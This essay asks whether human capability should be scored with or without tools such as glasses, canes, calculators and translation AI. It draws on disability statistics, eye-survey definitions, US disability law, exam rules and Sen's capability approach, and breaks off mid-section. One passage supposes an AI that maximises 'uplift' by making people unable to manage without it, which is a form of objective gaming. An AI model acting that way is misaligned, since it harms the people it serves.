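# Should human capability be measured with tools or without them?

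## Four ways to score the same person

Human capability is what a person can do, whether or not they are doing it. Doctors, examiners and national statistics offices all measure parts of it, and each must decide whether people may use their tools while being measured. An optician can test eyes with glasses on or off, and an examiner can allow or forbid calculators. Both results are correct, but they describe different things and may differ greatly. Artificial intelligence (AI) widens the gap between what people can do with their tools and without them, because it helps with reading, writing, planning and talking. Some researchers also want to give AI systems the goal of protecting or increasing human power. Such an AI would act on a measure of human capability while being one of the tools that the measure includes or excludes.

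Suppose a traveller knows the local language moderately well. Alone, the traveller handles 60% of conversations, meaning that both sides understand each other well enough to settle the matter at hand. With a translation AI on a phone, the traveller handles 90%. Someone who knows none of the language handles no conversations alone, but 85% with the same AI. We can use these invented figures to calculate four different scores for the traveller.

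The traveller's *unaided capability*, which is what a person can do without a stated set of tools and helpers, is 60. Here, the set is the AI. A language school wants this score before placing the traveller in a class because it reflects what the traveller knows. The set has to be stated because no test removes every tool and helper. Without the AI, the traveller still has spectacles, perhaps a phrasebook, and locals who are willing to speak slowly.

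*Aided capability* is what the same person can do with those tools and helpers present and working, and here it is 90. A friend wondering whether the traveller will cope with a month of flat-hunting needs this number and has little use for the 60.

*Uplift* is the score with the tool minus the score without it. For this traveller it is 30 points. The same app gives someone who knows none of the language an uplift of 85 points, so an uplift figure for the app has to specify the user.

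The last score is what the traveller adds to the AI: 90 less 85, or 5 points. An employer deciding whom to send abroad with the app would look at this score, and might conclude that knowledge of the language is hardly worth paying for. But the score doesn't measure that knowledge, since the two people are 60 points apart on their own and only 5 apart with the app. The score could be negative if the traveller kept overruling the AI when it was right.

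The pair's score of 90 also can't be calculated from the traveller's 60 and the AI's 85. Suppose the pair can only choose, in each conversation, between the traveller's own attempt and the AI's. If the AI fails only where the traveller would fail too, the pair can do no better than 85. If the two fail independently, and the traveller always knows when to step in, the traveller rescues 60% of the AI's 15 failures and the pair reaches 94. The pair's score depends on how much their failures overlap and how well the traveller spots the AI's failures, so someone has to measure it.

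The difference between aided capability and uplift has an older counterpart in political theory. The Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes, quotes a case that Peter Morriss discusses in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. Someone owns a machine that brings rain within six hours at the press of a button. Does the owner have the power to make rain on days when it would have rained anyway? Morriss answers that it depends on why one asks. A gardener who wants the plants watered cares that the owner can ensure rain, whether or not the day would have been wet anyway. The traveller would have managed 60 of every 100 conversations without the app. Someone who needs the conversations to go well will count those 60, but someone deciding whether to buy the app will not.

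### What "can" leaves open

All four scores rest on counts of conversations, which record *performance*, or what somebody did on particular occasions. Performance is only evidence of capability, which is what they can do under stated conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Abilities* (2010) recounts an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in a lifetime. The player still lacks the ability to hit the bull, because they could not do it again on request. A traveller who nods at an announcement without understanding it and happens to board the right train has likewise succeeded without the ability. Counts can also understate capability, since a tired or shy traveller may perform below what they can do.

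"Can" is ambiguous in a further way. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) reports that J. L. Austin found three uses of the word. It may mean that a person has the *ability* to do something, whether or not they have the chance to use it. It may mean that they have the *opportunity*, in that circumstances allow the action, whether or not they are any good at it. Or it may mean that they have both, and "really actually fully can here and now". Kittle's example of opportunity alone is a British citizen who is able to apply for a passport, however badly they fill in forms. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* has a clearer example: he could have smashed that lob, if he'd been any good at the smash.

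Philosophers usually describe the contrast as one between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player at the service line, with racquet and ball in hand, has the specific ability to serve. The same player, miles from any court and without a racquet, has only the general ability, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms. Morriss draws a similar line between *ability*, which is what a person could do in suitable conditions, and *ableness*, which is what they can do in their actual conditions, with the money, equipment and openings they have. Ableness does not depend on who is to blame for those conditions. In a passage that the Fair Start Movement quotes, Morriss remarks that if Abel cannot get out of a locked room, it will not matter to him whether someone locked him in on purpose or the wind blew the door shut. Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, considers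 the distinction important for measuring capabilities in the economist Amartya Sen's sense, the combinations of things a person is really able to do and be.

A general ability can depend on equipment, so general ability and ableness don't correspond to the traveller's scores of 60 and 90. Nobody tests a general ability to play tennis without a racquet. Kittle quotes a doctor who is shocked to hear that a patient with crippled hands can write. The patient uses a wand and a special computer with a very sensitive keyboard, and Kittle classes this as a general ability, which she keeps when the computer is in another room. He also imagines four people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only to music: one needs a particular song, one needs heavy metal, one needs classical music, and the fourth can use any music. All four have a general ability even when no music is playing, but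 the abilities differ in the conditions built into them. Kittle argues that a general ability always comes with a set of hypothetical circumstances against which to assess it. Those circumstances may or may not include equipment.

So whether tools count is a separate question from whether the person can act here and now. A traveller with a flat phone battery keeps the general ability to handle 90% of conversations with a translation AI, just as the tennis player far from a court keeps the general ability to serve, but has no specific ability to do so until the phone is charged. The traveller can also lack the opportunity to use an unaided capability, for instance when a clerk sits behind glass too thick to hear through. A full description of what the traveller can do has to specify both which tools count and whether it concerns suitable conditions or the present ones.

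Some philosophers of language would say that the scores differ only because the facts a speaker holds fixed in saying "can" vary with the conversation. Jane can ride her bike, given her legs and her training, but she can't, given that someone has stolen it. Both statements are true in their contexts, and by the same reasoning 60 and 90 are both true of the traveller. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a doubt about treating this as an account of ability itself, since it seems odd that what Jane is able to do should depend on the speaker's interests. Even if the view is right, it settles only the meaning of the word. A statistician with room for one column in a table still has to choose a context, and so does an engineer who can give a machine only one number to increase.

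### Power in bits

In information theory and robotics, *empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future states. It does not depend on what the agent wants or ends up doing. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example in which two agents are locked in separate rooms and only one agent has a key. The agent with the key has more empowerment even if it never opens the door.

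The unit is the bit, and one bit is a choice between two outcomes, each certain if chosen. If the traveller is in a restaurant with eight dishes and can reliably get any of them by asking, that is worth 3 bits, because it takes three halvings to narrow eight options to one (eight, four, two, one). If the traveller can name only two of the dishes, it is worth 1 bit. If the waiter brings the soup whatever anyone says, it is worth 0 bits, even if the soup is good. The traveller might have 3 bits with the translation AI and 1 bit without it, so the result again depends on the choice of baseline, as it did with 60 and 90.

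Influencing an outcome is slightly different from getting what one wants. If an app always swaps the dishes in the same way, so that asking for fish brings lamb and asking for lamb brings soup, every request still produces its own dish and the information measure still gives 3 bits. But a traveller who wants fish and hasn't worked out the pattern will get lamb. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this older measure has no clear interpretation in terms of the capability to attain goals. Their measure starts from how likely a person is to attain each of many possible goals, given a model of how people really behave, including their mistakes. It also gives 3 bits when a person can attain any one of eight goals with certainty.

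Scoring is harder when a helper doesn't wait for a request. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, takes the core of an agent's power to be the capacity to obtain what one might want, and counts a mafia godfather whose henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. The political theorist Brian Barry would have disagreed, because he distinguished people who exercise power from passive beneficiaries, who do well because of what others do. Suppose the translation AI rings the restaurant in advance and orders what the traveller would like. Abizadeh's test is whether the outcome would come about if the agent were to favour it, so the traveller passes as long as different wishes would have led to a different order. Yang and colleagues measure only the link between a person's actions and what follows, so on their measure the traveller gets no credit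 for the order, having done nothing. They regard that as a strength, since a state can stay within reach while other agents do all the work of reaching it, and a count of reachable states would miss the change. This view has some merit, because when the AI guesses wrong, the traveller can send the dish back only if the traveller's words still make a difference.

### What a baseline does to an AI's instructions

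A poor choice of baseline makes a statistician's table misleading, and it changes what an AI does if the AI is supposed to increase the score.

Heitzig and Potham want an AI to pursue long-term human power without having to know what any particular person wants. Their measure includes the AI's own behaviour, so a goal that the traveller can reach only because the AI will translate still counts as reachable. This is an *AI-inclusive measure* of human power, computed with the AI acting as it actually would, whereas an *AI-removed measure* is computed as if the AI were absent or inactive. Yang and colleagues, who study the harm an assistant can do to bystanders, make an intermediate choice and compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same place, for example one that acts at random.

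The two measures can differ in the direction of a change as well as its size. Skills fade without practice, and a traveller with a good translation app has little reason to practise. Suppose the traveller's unaided score drops to 40 after a year. Meanwhile, the app has improved enough that the traveller now handles 95% of conversations with it, and the person who knows none of the language handles 94%.

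| Score | At the start | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided capability | 60 | 40 |
| Aided capability | 90 | 95 |
| Uplift | 30 | 55 |
| What the traveller adds to the AI | 5 | 1 |

The AI has helped the traveller by the AI-inclusive measure, since the traveller gets more done than before, but has done harm by the AI-removed measure, since the traveller has lost a third of what they could once do alone. Losing an unaided skill through relying on a tool is called *deskilling*. Uplift handles it worst, because it counts the loss as a gain. Uplift has risen by 25 points, but only 5 of those come from better results, and the other 20 come from the traveller's forgetting. An AI that tried to maximise uplift would score well by making people unable to manage without it.

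Neither of the other two baselines is a safe target for an AI by itself. An AI told to raise the traveller's aided score this month would translate everything and never suggest that the traveller try a sentence alone. An AI told to protect the unaided score might teach the traveller patiently, but it could follow the instruction just as well by staying switched off. The unaided score would then stay at 60, and the traveller would still fail in 40 of every 100 conversations.

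How bad the fall from 60 to 40 is depends on what one thinks the app has become, and there are two views on this. One is that a tool can be part of the person. Philosophers debate whether a man called Otto, who keeps in a notebook what other people keep in memory, has a mind that includes the notebook. If the translation AI can be part of the traveller in the same way, then 40 is the score of a traveller with a part missing, and it is no more the true score than a runner's time with one leg tied up.

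The other line of argument starts from the fact that tools fail. Batteries run down, networks drop out and companies withdraw their products. The traveller is then left with *fallback capability*, what a person used to a tool can do when it fails. This is now 40, where it would once have been 60. How heavily to count the lost 20 points depends partly on the app's *availability*, the probability that it works and can be used when needed. That effect can be calculated. The weight also depends on which conversations go wrong. A traveller who cannot tell a doctor about an allergy may be seriously harmed, whereas one who cannot order dinner will eat something else.

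## How disability surveys, eye tests and examinations treat equipment

Disability researchers had to choose between the traveller's two main scores long before people carried translation AIs. Someone with bad knees may be able to climb stairs with a rail and a stick but not without them. *The disablement process* (Verbrugge and Jette, 1994) defines *intrinsic disability* as the difficulty a person has without help from people or equipment, and *actual disability* as the difficulty that remains with that help. Verbrugge and Jette thought both worth measuring, for political as well as scientific reasons. The political reason is probably that if a government publishes only actual disability, its figures leave out the people who manage because of its rails and sticks, and a minister may conclude that nobody needs rails. If it publishes only intrinsic disability, it cannot show that the rails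 helped.

Verbrugge and Jette also describe disability as a gap between what a person can do and what the surroundings demand. A walking stick narrows the gap by helping the person climb the stairs, while moving the bed downstairs narrows it by removing the need to climb. Verbrugge and Jette complain that surveys tend to overlook adjustments like moving the bed. "Unaided" is also harder to define for these adjustments, since an assessor won't move the bed back upstairs to test the person without them.

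### Four digits for one walk

The World Health Organization (WHO) made a similar separation in its *International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health* (ICF, 2001). The ICF gives each activity a code, such as d4500 for walking less than a kilometre, and adds digits that rate difficulty from 0 (none) through mild, moderate and severe to 4 (complete). Two of these digits are standard. One rates *performance*, which is what a person does in their current environment with any devices and helpers they have there. The other rates *capacity*, which is the highest level the person could probably reach in a standardised environment, normally without devices or help. The standardised environment may be a real test room or an imagined setting, but it must affect everybody in the same way so that countries can compare their figures.

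Either the performance digit or the capacity digit can indicate the greater problem. A person who cannot walk far may get around well with equipment that society provides, and so have a capacity limitation but no performance problem. Someone with HIV and no symptoms may be fully able to work but have no job because employers discriminate. Performance records what people do, which could also reflect their preferences, so WHO tells coders to ignore choices unrelated to health, such as not wanting to know the neighbours.

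WHO illustrates the two digits with a man who lost a leg in an accident at work. He walks with a cane, and the pavements near his home are steep and slippery. Assessors judge his performance on those pavements with the cane, and his capacity on a flat, dry surface without it. Because both the cane and the surface change, the difference between the digits does not measure the effect of the cane alone. To separate the two effects, an assessor also needs two digits that WHO makes optional, capacity with assistance and performance without it. The full set might look like this, with invented scores:

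| Difficulty in walking (0 to 4) | With the cane | Without the cane |
|---|---|---|
| On his own street | 2 (performance) | 4 (optional) |
| On a flat test floor | 1 (optional) | 3 (capacity) |

The cane removes two steps of difficulty on either surface, and the street adds one. The standard digits, 2 and 3, are only one step apart. If the street were a little worse and his performance slipped to 3, both digits would be 3, and a reader might conclude that neither the cane nor the street made any difference. WHO's own example gives the man a 3 for both, but it also calls his performance problem "moderate", which is a 2 on WHO's scale, so either the digit or the word is presumably a mistake. A council deciding whether to buy canes or repave the hill would need all four digits.

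WHO describes capacity without assistance as the person's "true ability", which is a loaded name for one cell of a table. The coding works just as well without that name.

Assessors sometimes cannot observe what a person can do unaided. WHO's *How to use the ICF* (2013), a draft manual, notes that an assessor can take away a walking stick but cannot safely take away a medicine or an implanted device. Other activities, such as getting on with friends, cannot be separated from their surroundings. The manual suggests approximating, looking up earlier records, or assessing the person in several settings. Earlier records can mislead if the person's skills have since faded, as the traveller's did.

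"Assistance" in the ICF covers help from both people and equipment. *A Population Survey in Italy Based on the ICF Classification* analysed 200 people with severe disability and looked separately at support from other people and at the effect of devices, policies and services. Support from other people, especially relatives, had the larger effect. An "unaided" score that excluded equipment but allowed help from relatives would have left most of the assistance in place.

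WHO used another pair of terms in its *World Report on Ageing and Health* (2015). *Intrinsic capacity* is all the physical and mental capacities a person can draw on. *Functional ability* is what the person is able to be and do, given those capacities and their surroundings, including assistive devices. The report limits this to things people "have reason to value", a phrase it shares with Amartya Sen. Functional ability differs from ICF performance, which is what a person actually does. An old woman who could get to the market with her walking frame but seldom goes still has the ability. WHO defines healthy ageing as developing and maintaining functional ability, the aided quantity, and aims to catch declines in intrinsic capacity early and slow them. By this definition, a person can age well while their unaided capacities decline, if their surroundings make up the difference.

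### Glasses "within the skin"

A census has room for very few questions on disability and usually cannot ask each one twice. The Washington Group on Disability Statistics, a body of national statistical offices set up under the United Nations, wrote six for the purpose. Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *The Washington Group Short Set on Functioning* (2017) gives the wording of the first three as follows:

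- "Do you have difficulty seeing, even if wearing glasses?"
- "Do you have difficulty hearing, even if using a hearing aid?"
- "Do you have difficulty walking or climbing steps?"

The other questions are about remembering or concentrating, washing or dressing, and communicating in one's usual language. People answer on a four-point scale from no difficulty to "cannot do it at all".

The census measures vision with glasses and hearing with hearing aids, but it measures walking without any device or helper. Anyone who needs a crutch or an arm to lean on therefore counts as having difficulty walking. This rule appears only in the notes for survey staff, so respondents do not hear it. A man who walks comfortably with a stick may well answer "no difficulty" unless the interviewer has been trained to probe.

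The Washington Group on Disability Statistics' *Do the questions refer to the use of assistive devices?* explains why the group's survey questions treat glasses differently from most other devices. The questions are meant to find people who would risk being shut out of ordinary life if nobody accommodated them, so they generally ask about functioning without devices or assistance. Glasses are an exception because in many cultures they are very common and correct the difficulty almost completely. The group regards them, and to a lesser extent hearing aids, as "within the skin", or part of the person. If it asked about sight without glasses, a huge number of people would report difficulty, and most of them would be at no risk of exclusion.

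This reasoning is sound for glasses. A short-sighted person with glasses and a spare pair needs nothing from the ministry that commissioned the census, while a wheelchair user who moves fast on level ground still needs ramps. The reasoning is weaker for hearing aids. The group concedes that they are less common, and people who wear them often still struggle to hear in noisy rooms.

The group allows countries where glasses or hearing aids are uncommon to drop the clause about glasses. This probably does little damage to international comparison. The clause applies only to people who own glasses and use them, and interviewers must not ask how well someone would see if they had a pair, so dropping it changes few answers where few people have glasses. More interestingly, the permission implies that the same glasses can be "within the skin", or part of the person, in one country and a piece of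 equipment in another, depending on how many people there wear them.

### The people an eye chart left out

A person's score "with glasses" depends on which glasses are used. Eye surveys distinguish three measures of acuity. *Uncorrected* acuity is what a person sees without glasses or contact lenses. *Presenting* acuity is what they see with the glasses or lenses they wear to the examination, if any. *Best-corrected* acuity is what they see through the best lenses an examiner can find, which may not be lenses they own. The last two are both aided scores, except that presenting acuity is the unaided score for someone who owns no glasses.

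For decades the International Classification of Diseases, WHO's standard list of diagnoses, defined visual impairment by best-corrected acuity, which is how sharply a person sees with the best possible glasses. The threshold was 6/18, meaning that a person had to stand at 6 metres to read what a normal eye reads at 18. A farmer who had never owned glasses and could not recognise a face across the road was not visually impaired under this definition if glasses would have fixed the problem.

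In *Global magnitude of visual impairment caused by uncorrected refractive errors in 2004*, Resnikoff, Pascolini and colleagues estimated how many people were visually impaired only because they lacked the right glasses. Essentially, they took the share of people whose vision was below 6/18 with the glasses they arrived in, if any, and subtracted the share who stayed below it with the best correction. If 10% of a village fell below the line on arrival and 6% still did with the best lenses, the remaining 4% needed only better glasses. Applied to surveys from 31 countries and extrapolated to the rest, the method gave 153 million people, 8 million of them blind. Under the older definition, the estimate for 2002 was 161 million visually impaired people, so adding the 153 million nearly doubled the total, to 314 million. Much of the 153 million estimate rests on extrapolation, and Resnikoff and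 colleagues put the range at 123 to 184 million.

Dandona and Dandona (2006), in *Revision of visual impairment definitions in the International Statistical Classification of Diseases*, had earlier estimated a lower number, about 98 million, or 38% of everyone with visual impairment. By either estimate, the old definition missed more than a third of the people it might have been expected to count, and those people were the easiest to help.

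Dandona and Dandona attack the old definition by applying its logic to cataract. If people without spectacles are not impaired because spectacles would help them, then most people blinded by cataract are not impaired either, because surgery would restore their sight, and nobody accepts that. *Towards better estimates of uncorrected presbyopia* reports a similar complaint from specialists, who called the definition meaningless where no optical correction was available. These are good arguments against using best-corrected acuity to count people who see badly, but it is still worth measuring. Resnikoff and colleagues needed it for their subtraction, and it identifies the people whom glasses cannot help, a number that a health ministry needs when planning surgery.

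The switch to presenting acuity came in stages. *2020 and now*, a review of blindness prevention, dates it to 2006, while Resnikoff and colleagues still expected the formal revision in 2009. In ICD-11, the current edition of the classification, *Vision impairment including blindness* (2026) recommends that researchers record all three readings.

WHO now has an indicator that requires three readings of each person's vision. Effective refractive error coverage is the percentage of people needing correction who have one that works. *Effective refractive error coverage* (McCormick, Mactaggart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the calculation with a small survey. Fifty people have no glasses but would reach 6/12 with the right pair. Another fifty wear glasses. Of these, 20 can see 6/12 without them and are excluded, 25 reach 6/12 only with their glasses, and 5 fall short but would reach it with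 better ones. Coverage is therefore 25 out of 80, or 31%. The uncorrected reading shows who needs glasses, the presenting reading, taken with any glasses the person already wears, shows whose glasses work, and the best-corrected reading excludes people whose vision glasses cannot correct to 6/12.

Laser surgery does not fit this scheme because an examiner cannot remove the correction to test the patient without it. A patient whose operation succeeded reads the chart unaided and looks like someone who never needed help. WHO's *Vision and eyecare* therefore uses surgical history instead, and counts people who have had such surgery and see well as having had their need met.

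Bourne, Cicinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Effective refractive error coverage in adults*, estimated that 65.8% of people aged 50 and over who needed glasses in 2023 had ones that corrected their vision adequately. The figure was 84.0% in high-income countries and 28.3% in sub-Saharan Africa. About a third of the older people who need glasses therefore have none or have inadequate ones, even though glasses are the standard example of a tool too ordinary to mention.

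### Two pilots and an Act of Congress

In American law, whether people were assessed with or without treatment decided who could bring a case. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people with an impairment that "substantially limits one or more of the major life activities", wording quoted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *The Dynamics of Disability* (2002). This wording does not specify which assessment applies.

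Twin sisters Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton applied to fly passenger jets for United Air Lines. Each saw 20/200 or worse without lenses (6/60 in metric notation) and 20/20 with them. United rejected them because it required at least 20/100 without lenses. They sued, and in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) the Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two. Unlike the airline, the majority assessed the sisters with their lenses in. It held that they were not substantially limited in anything, so they had no disability and the Americans with Disabilities Act did not protect them.

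Besides relying on the Act's wording, the majority argued that judging people as they would be without treatment would force courts to speculate, and might lead them to overlook a drug's side effects, which can themselves be disabling. The Act also stated that some 43 million Americans had disabilities. An estimate that ignored treatment exceeded 160 million, so the majority inferred that Congress could not have meant to ignore treatment. Justice Stevens objected in his dissent that a person who walks well on an artificial leg would lose the Act's protection because the leg worked well, even though an employer might reject them for having it. On the same day, the court applied its rule to a mechanic with severe high blood pressure and judged him as he was on his medication.

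Congress reversed the rule in the ADA Amendments Act of 2008. Courts must now ignore the helpful effects of "mitigating measures" when deciding whether an impairment is substantially limiting. These measures include medication, artificial limbs, hearing aids, mobility devices and assistive technology, as well as learned behaviour and the brain's own adaptations, such as the ways someone with sight in one eye comes to judge distance. "Unaided" therefore has a broader meaning in this statute than in any eye test, because courts must disregard the help people get from skills as well as equipment.

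Ordinary eyeglasses and contact lenses are the exception. Courts still consider their effect when deciding whether someone is disabled, so the twins would probably lose again. But Congress dealt with their complaint separately, by barring employers from using uncorrected eyesight as a hiring standard unless the standard is job-related and necessary to the business. An airline that wants pilots who can see without glasses now has to justify the requirement, which it might do by arguing that glasses can come off in an emergency.

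### Calculators, readers and AI in the examination room

Mathematics examinations differ in whether they allow calculators. TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science, has barred them for pupils aged about ten and allowed them for those aged about fourteen. PISA, the OECD's test of fifteen-year-olds, permits them, in keeping with its aim of testing whether students can use mathematics in life outside school. England's GCSE in mathematics, which most pupils sit at sixteen, has three equally weighted papers, one without a calculator and two with. The SAT, which American universities use in admissions, had a section without calculators until it moved to a digital format, a change completed in 2024. Candidates can now use a calculator throughout, and the testing software includes one.

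These rules follow from what the examiner wants to find out. If a ten-year-old multiplies 38 by 7 on a calculator, the teacher doesn't learn whether the child can multiply. An older pupil who uses a calculator to find the height of a tower from its shadow still has to set up the calculation, which is the skill the question is meant to test.

England's arrangement tests pupils both with and without a calculator, then combines the marks. A pupil who scores 30% on the paper without a calculator and 75% on each of the two papers with one averages 60%, as does a pupil who scores 60% on all three. The certificate therefore shows the same mark for a pupil who depends heavily on the calculator and one who barely benefits from it.

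Exam rules for disabled candidates have to separate the skill being tested from the other skills the exam requires. The bodies that run GCSEs let some candidates have a person read the questions aloud, except where the paper tests reading. There they allow only text-to-speech software, because they consider a candidate who uses it to be working independently. The candidate may hear much the same thing either way, so treating the software differently from a human reader depends on a view of independence that a stricter examiner could reasonably dispute.

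AI is harder to accommodate in an examination than a calculator because it can set up the problem as well as solve it. If an examination allowed unrestricted use of AI, many candidates would mainly be showing what they add to it. In 2025 the University of Sydney began dividing its assessments into two types. "Secure" assessments are supervised, and teachers can ban AI in them. Students do "open" assessments in their own time, and teachers may advise on the use of AI but cannot forbid it.

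The university allows AI in unsupervised work partly because graduates will work with AI and ought to practise, and partly because it cannot enforce a ban. Under a ban, the mark for an essay written at home reflects an unknown amount of help, with students who cheat getting more than those who obey. Without the ban, the university at least knows roughly what the mark measures. Experiments are still needed to show whether open work with AI prepares students for supervised assessments or makes them do worse in them.

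### Where the pattern breaks

People who have to establish needs or entitlements tend to exclude tools from the assessment, as the Washington Group does for walking and Congress did in 2008. People describing daily life usually include them, as with ICF performance and presenting acuity. Tools that almost everyone has and that almost always work, most clearly glasses, usually stop being counted as tools.

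A census that follows the Washington Group measures people's hearing with their hearing aids, while American courts in disability discrimination cases have to assess it without them. The device is the same, so the difference must come from the decision being made. The census is meant to identify people at risk of exclusion, and it assumes that a good hearing aid removes most of that risk. A court may be judging an employer who turned someone away because of the hearing aid, and counting the device would let the employer escape liability.

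Some entitlement rules also assess people with their equipment. American social security law defines blindness as vision of 20/200 or less in the better eye with a correcting lens. Eye researchers stopped using this best-corrected standard in their statistics, but it makes good sense here because someone who only lacks glasses needs glasses rather than a pension. The assessment for Britain's Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, is cleverer. It considers what claimants can do with the aids they normally use, or could reasonably be expected to use, and then awards points for needing them. Claimants score points for reading if they need a special device to do it, but not if they need only glasses or contact lenses.

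"Need" has two senses here. A woman with good glasses needs them because she sees poorly without them, but she doesn't need anyone to buy her a pair. Her uncorrected acuity reflects the first sense and her presenting acuity the second. WHO's coverage indicator works because it separates the two, counting everyone who depends on correction in the denominator and only those who have a working correction in the numerator.

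The cost of testing also affects whether agencies measure people with or without equipment, and it may matter as much as any view about what belongs to the person. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded that no single definition of disability could serve every purpose. They described how the US Social Security Administration, which faces millions of applicants a year, relies on a list of more than 100 conditions severe enough to be presumed disabling. Officials who use such a list do not need to watch each applicant try to work with and without equipment.

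Tests and surveys do not count every common tool as part of a person's ability. Calculators are at least as widespread as glasses and more dependable, yet schools still test arithmetic without them, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. Walking sticks are also common and reliable, but the Washington Group asks about walking without them because they do not make walking easy. Assessors seem to count a tool as part of a person's ability only when it is common, restores the ability almost fully, and leaves nobody with a reason to care about the unaided ability. Optical lenses meet these conditions for most purposes, but they did not for United's pilots because the airline cared about uncorrected eyesight.

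The traveller's translation AI would not pass yet, because one conversation in ten still fails. The Washington Group's question on communication would not record this difficulty anyway, since it excludes difficulty with an unfamiliar language. A better test case is someone who has speech damage from a stroke and talks through an AI that reconstructs the words. Under the group's general rule, that person has difficulty communicating, however fluent the result. If such systems became as common and as good as spectacles, the group's reasoning would favour adding "even if using" one to the question.

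A statistician who counted an AI system as assistive equipment would face a problem that glasses don't pose. The ICF requires the same standardised environment for everyone. A cane or a lens of a given strength changes little over decades, but an AI system can change within months. If a stroke patient's aided score rises from one survey to the next, the patient may have recovered some speech or the company may have released a better model. To tell which, the assessor would have to keep the old model running and retest the patient on it, or measure the patient without AI.

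## Tools and helpers as part of what a person is free to do

American courts must ignore a hearing aid when deciding whether its wearer is disabled. Amartya Sen's *capability approach* would count the hearing aid, along with almost anything else that affects what the wearer can do. Sen introduced the approach in a 1979 lecture called "Equality of What?". Those who wanted a more equal society usually proposed comparing what people own or how satisfied they are. Sen proposed comparing what people are really able to do and be. This idea is the basis of the strongest case for counting tools as part of human capability.

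### Sen's bicycle

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, explains the approach with a bicycle. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is that it provides transport. Someone who has a bicycle and can ride it can get about in a way they otherwise couldn't, and this ability is a capability. Getting about may also give them pleasure, which economists call utility. Sen argues that the standard of living lies in the ability to get about. Ownership is the wrong thing to measure because an owner may be too disabled to ride. Measuring pleasure doesn't work either, since a cheerful person may be happy without being able to move around at all, and that doesn't mean they live well.

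Sen uses *functionings* to mean the things a person manages to do or be, such as reading, staying healthy or getting to work. A person's *capability set* is all the combinations of functionings open to them. It contains combinations because some options exclude others. In *Disadvantage*, the political philosophers Wolff and de Shalit describe someone who can afford a theatre ticket or a good meal, but not both. Similarly, a traveller whose phone battery will last for one long conversation can use it either to see a doctor or to view a flat.

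*Conversion factors* determine how much a person can do with a given resource. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* recounts Sen's comparison of two people with the same resources, one of whom can do less with them because of a disability. For a translation app, the conversion factors include the user's hearing and whether local landlords are willing to speak into a phone.

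The argument for counting tools can then be put in four steps:

1. A measure of capability should show what a person is really able to do and be.
2. What a person is able to do depends jointly on their resources, their own characteristics and their surroundings.
3. A tool that the person can obtain and use is one of their resources.
4. So a measure that leaves out the tool gives a wrong account of what the person is able to do.

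The first step limits the argument to measuring what a person can do in life. The argument therefore applies to a ministry that wants immigrants to be able to find homes, but it gives a language school no reason to allow the app in a test that places the traveller in a class. The second step is hard to dispute. It is less obvious that an AI service is one of the traveller's resources, since the traveller can use it only while a company chooses to run it.

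### An equation with the AI in it

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn Sen's approach into a model for judging whether AI systems benefit people. For one person at one time, the model is

b = f(x; s, c)

Here x lists the resources the person uses, c lists their personal characteristics, and s describes the society they live in. The function f is a pattern of use, meaning a way of using the resources, and b is the resulting list of functionings. London and Heidari give the example of an older woman who wants to read books of her own choosing. Her eyesight and knowledge of English belong to c, while s includes whether there are libraries and whether social norms allow her to visit them. The books and the means of getting to the library belong to x, and the pattern of use f is going there to borrow and read them.

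The woman can choose her resources from a set X, which contains every list of resources practically accessible to her, and she can choose her pattern of use from a set F. At the moment of choosing, she cannot alter c or s. Her freedom, Q, is everything she could reach by some choice of the two:

Q = { b : b = f(x; s, c) for some x in X and some f in F }

London and Heidari include only functionings that matter to some plausible plan of life.

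In this model, an AI system is a commodity if, for example, the person could buy it, and knowing how to use it is also a resource. The AI therefore adds to Q whatever the person could do with it, without a separate decision to include it. The model also counts tools the person has not yet acquired. A traveller who could easily afford a translation app but has never installed one already has the capabilities it would bring, whereas ICF performance would reflect only what the traveller does now.

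Counting the AI in x does not hide the traveller's own skill, because that stays in c. In the model, the year in which the traveller's language fades looks like this:

| | Skill in the language (in c) | Reachable with the AI in X | Reachable with the AI taken out of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Moderate | Order dinner, rent a flat, see a doctor | Order dinner, rent a flat |
| A year later | Weak | Order dinner, rent a flat, see a doctor | Order dinner |

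Q would not change, so finding the loss would require examining c or recalculating Q without the AI. The model can therefore produce both an aided and an unaided score, although London and Heidari define freedom using the whole of X.

London and Heidari also model a person at a single moment. They note that c changes over longer periods, as when a learner practises putting letters together until reading becomes a skill, but they leave out how actions and capabilities affect each other over a whole life. A model of one moment cannot show that the app has replaced the traveller's practice. Their first condition for a permissible interaction with an AI would not detect the loss either, because it requires only that the person still has some way to live above a basic minimum, and the traveller with the app plainly has one. They call this condition weak and add another to protect people's own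 plans.

A person's plans affect whether an AI can supply a given functioning. London and Heidari point out that fishing may be part of a good life for one person, while for another it is just one of several ways to be close to nature. The same is true of speaking a foreign language. A traveller who only wants a flat loses little if a translation app does the talking. For someone who has always wanted to speak Portuguese with their grandmother, speaking without help is itself a functioning, and no app can add it to Q. The capability approach can therefore give weight to an unaided ability if somebody has reason to want it for its own sake.

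### Why nobody is wholly unaided

Much of c came from outside the person, which weakens the objection that c records what the person can do while x records only what the person has. In London and Heidari's account of learning to read, the student needs a teacher and suitable materials before practice can produce the skill. Martha Nussbaum, a philosopher who developed her own version of the capability approach, distinguishes three kinds of capability, as Qizilbash explains in *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*. "Basic" capabilities are a person's innate equipment, "internal" capabilities are developed states of the person, such as being able to read, and "combined" capabilities are internal ones together with suitable outside conditions.

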